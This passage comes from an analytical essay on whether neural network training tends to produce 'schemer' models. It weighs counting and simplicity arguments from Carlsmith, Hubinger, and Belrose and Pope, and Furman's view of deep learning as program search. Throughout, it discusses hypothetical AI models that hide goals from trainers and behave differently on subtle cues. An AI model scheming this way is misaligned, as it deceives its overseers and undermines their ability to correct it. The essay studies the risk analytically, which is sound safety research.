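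The parody refutes the assumption that training is equally likely to return any function that fits. No version of the Bayesian hypothesis assumes this, because random weights already produce some functions far more often than others. Several replies to Belrose and Pope therefore say that one should count weight settings or programs instead of functions. One reply explains that counting and simplicity then amount to the same thing, because a short specification leaves many bits free and each way of filling them gives another program. Another participant asks what counting adds once one weights by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

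The corrected argument needs the function claim for unfamiliar inputs, as Hubinger's low-path case does. It also needs an estimate of how much volume schemers take up, and that estimate can reverse the answer. If the model has already learned a concept of what its trainers want, the pointer in the earlier example might take only 30 bits instead of 100. The honest model would then be about a thousand times as probable as the schemer.

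Even a correct count of weight settings may not predict what training finds. In the binary perceptron, most solutions are isolated, but the algorithms that succeed find solutions in rare clusters. The theorems behind this don't cover SGD on deep networks, but they show that an algorithm need not find the most common kind of solution, even when that kind is a huge majority.

Carlsmith finds a looser, "hazy" version more convincing. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. This doesn't need the strong claim, because it only sets a starting estimate when little is known. It is still a reason to investigate scheming. But Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning would once have given substantial weight to massive overfitting, so the estimate should change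 a lot once there is evidence about what training does.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting can't justify a number that low, because removing an argument for scheming is not evidence against it. They also give some positive reasons to doubt that scheming will emerge. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Here too they are inferring what kind of model training will produce from the bias of training, which requires at least the qualitative claim.

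They also cite networks that Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained to do badly on new data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Their weights were close to those of a network that SGD found, which scored 98.5%. The result shows that bad solutions exist near good ones, but not how much volume the bad ones take up. If they take up very little, a posterior sampler would avoid them as reliably as SGD does.

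One of their objections doesn't depend on SGD. They doubt that a network stores its goal in a separate slot, and think that talk of goals mostly summarises patterns of behaviour. If they are right, goals aren't well defined enough for Carlsmith to count or for Hubinger to compare by length, even if SGD samples perfectly from the posterior.

### Deep learning as program search

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian method that gives shorter programs higher prior probabilities. No computer can run it exactly, and even the approximations take exponential time.

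Furman's best evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. One network learned addition modulo 113 from about 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised the examples, then developed a method that places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. At around the same time, it began to get new pairs right. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a unit that detects dog heads combines units that detect eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Furman also cites an experiment in which the same network generalised from real labels but memorised random ones, and suggests that only the real labels could be generated by a short program.

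The qualitative claim is enough for all of this. Furman concedes that the harder question is how SGD could carry out such a search, since SGD uses only local information, whereas Bayesian learning in effect searches all the weights at once. Furman suspects that the explanation is mainly how weights map to functions, not gradient noise, partly because training works with many optimisers. Furman sketches a mechanism in which simpler programs lie on downhill paths to more complex ones, so training can build up a solution in stages.

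The hypothesis could therefore be true even if the global weight claim and the function claim are both false. It may even require SGD to differ from exact Bayesian inference, because a learner that had to weigh every program would face the exponential search that Furman wants to avoid.

However, a search that moves through simpler programs doesn't always reach the simplest program that fits the data. Long parities, for example, have very short programs that ordinary networks fail to find. Hubinger's low-path case requires training to find the simplest program, so Furman's evidence gives it little support.

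The same limit applies to honest models. The goal that trainers intend might have a short description but no useful intermediate steps. Training could then produce a more complicated set of rules that earns the same reward, even if the posterior strongly favours the intended goal.
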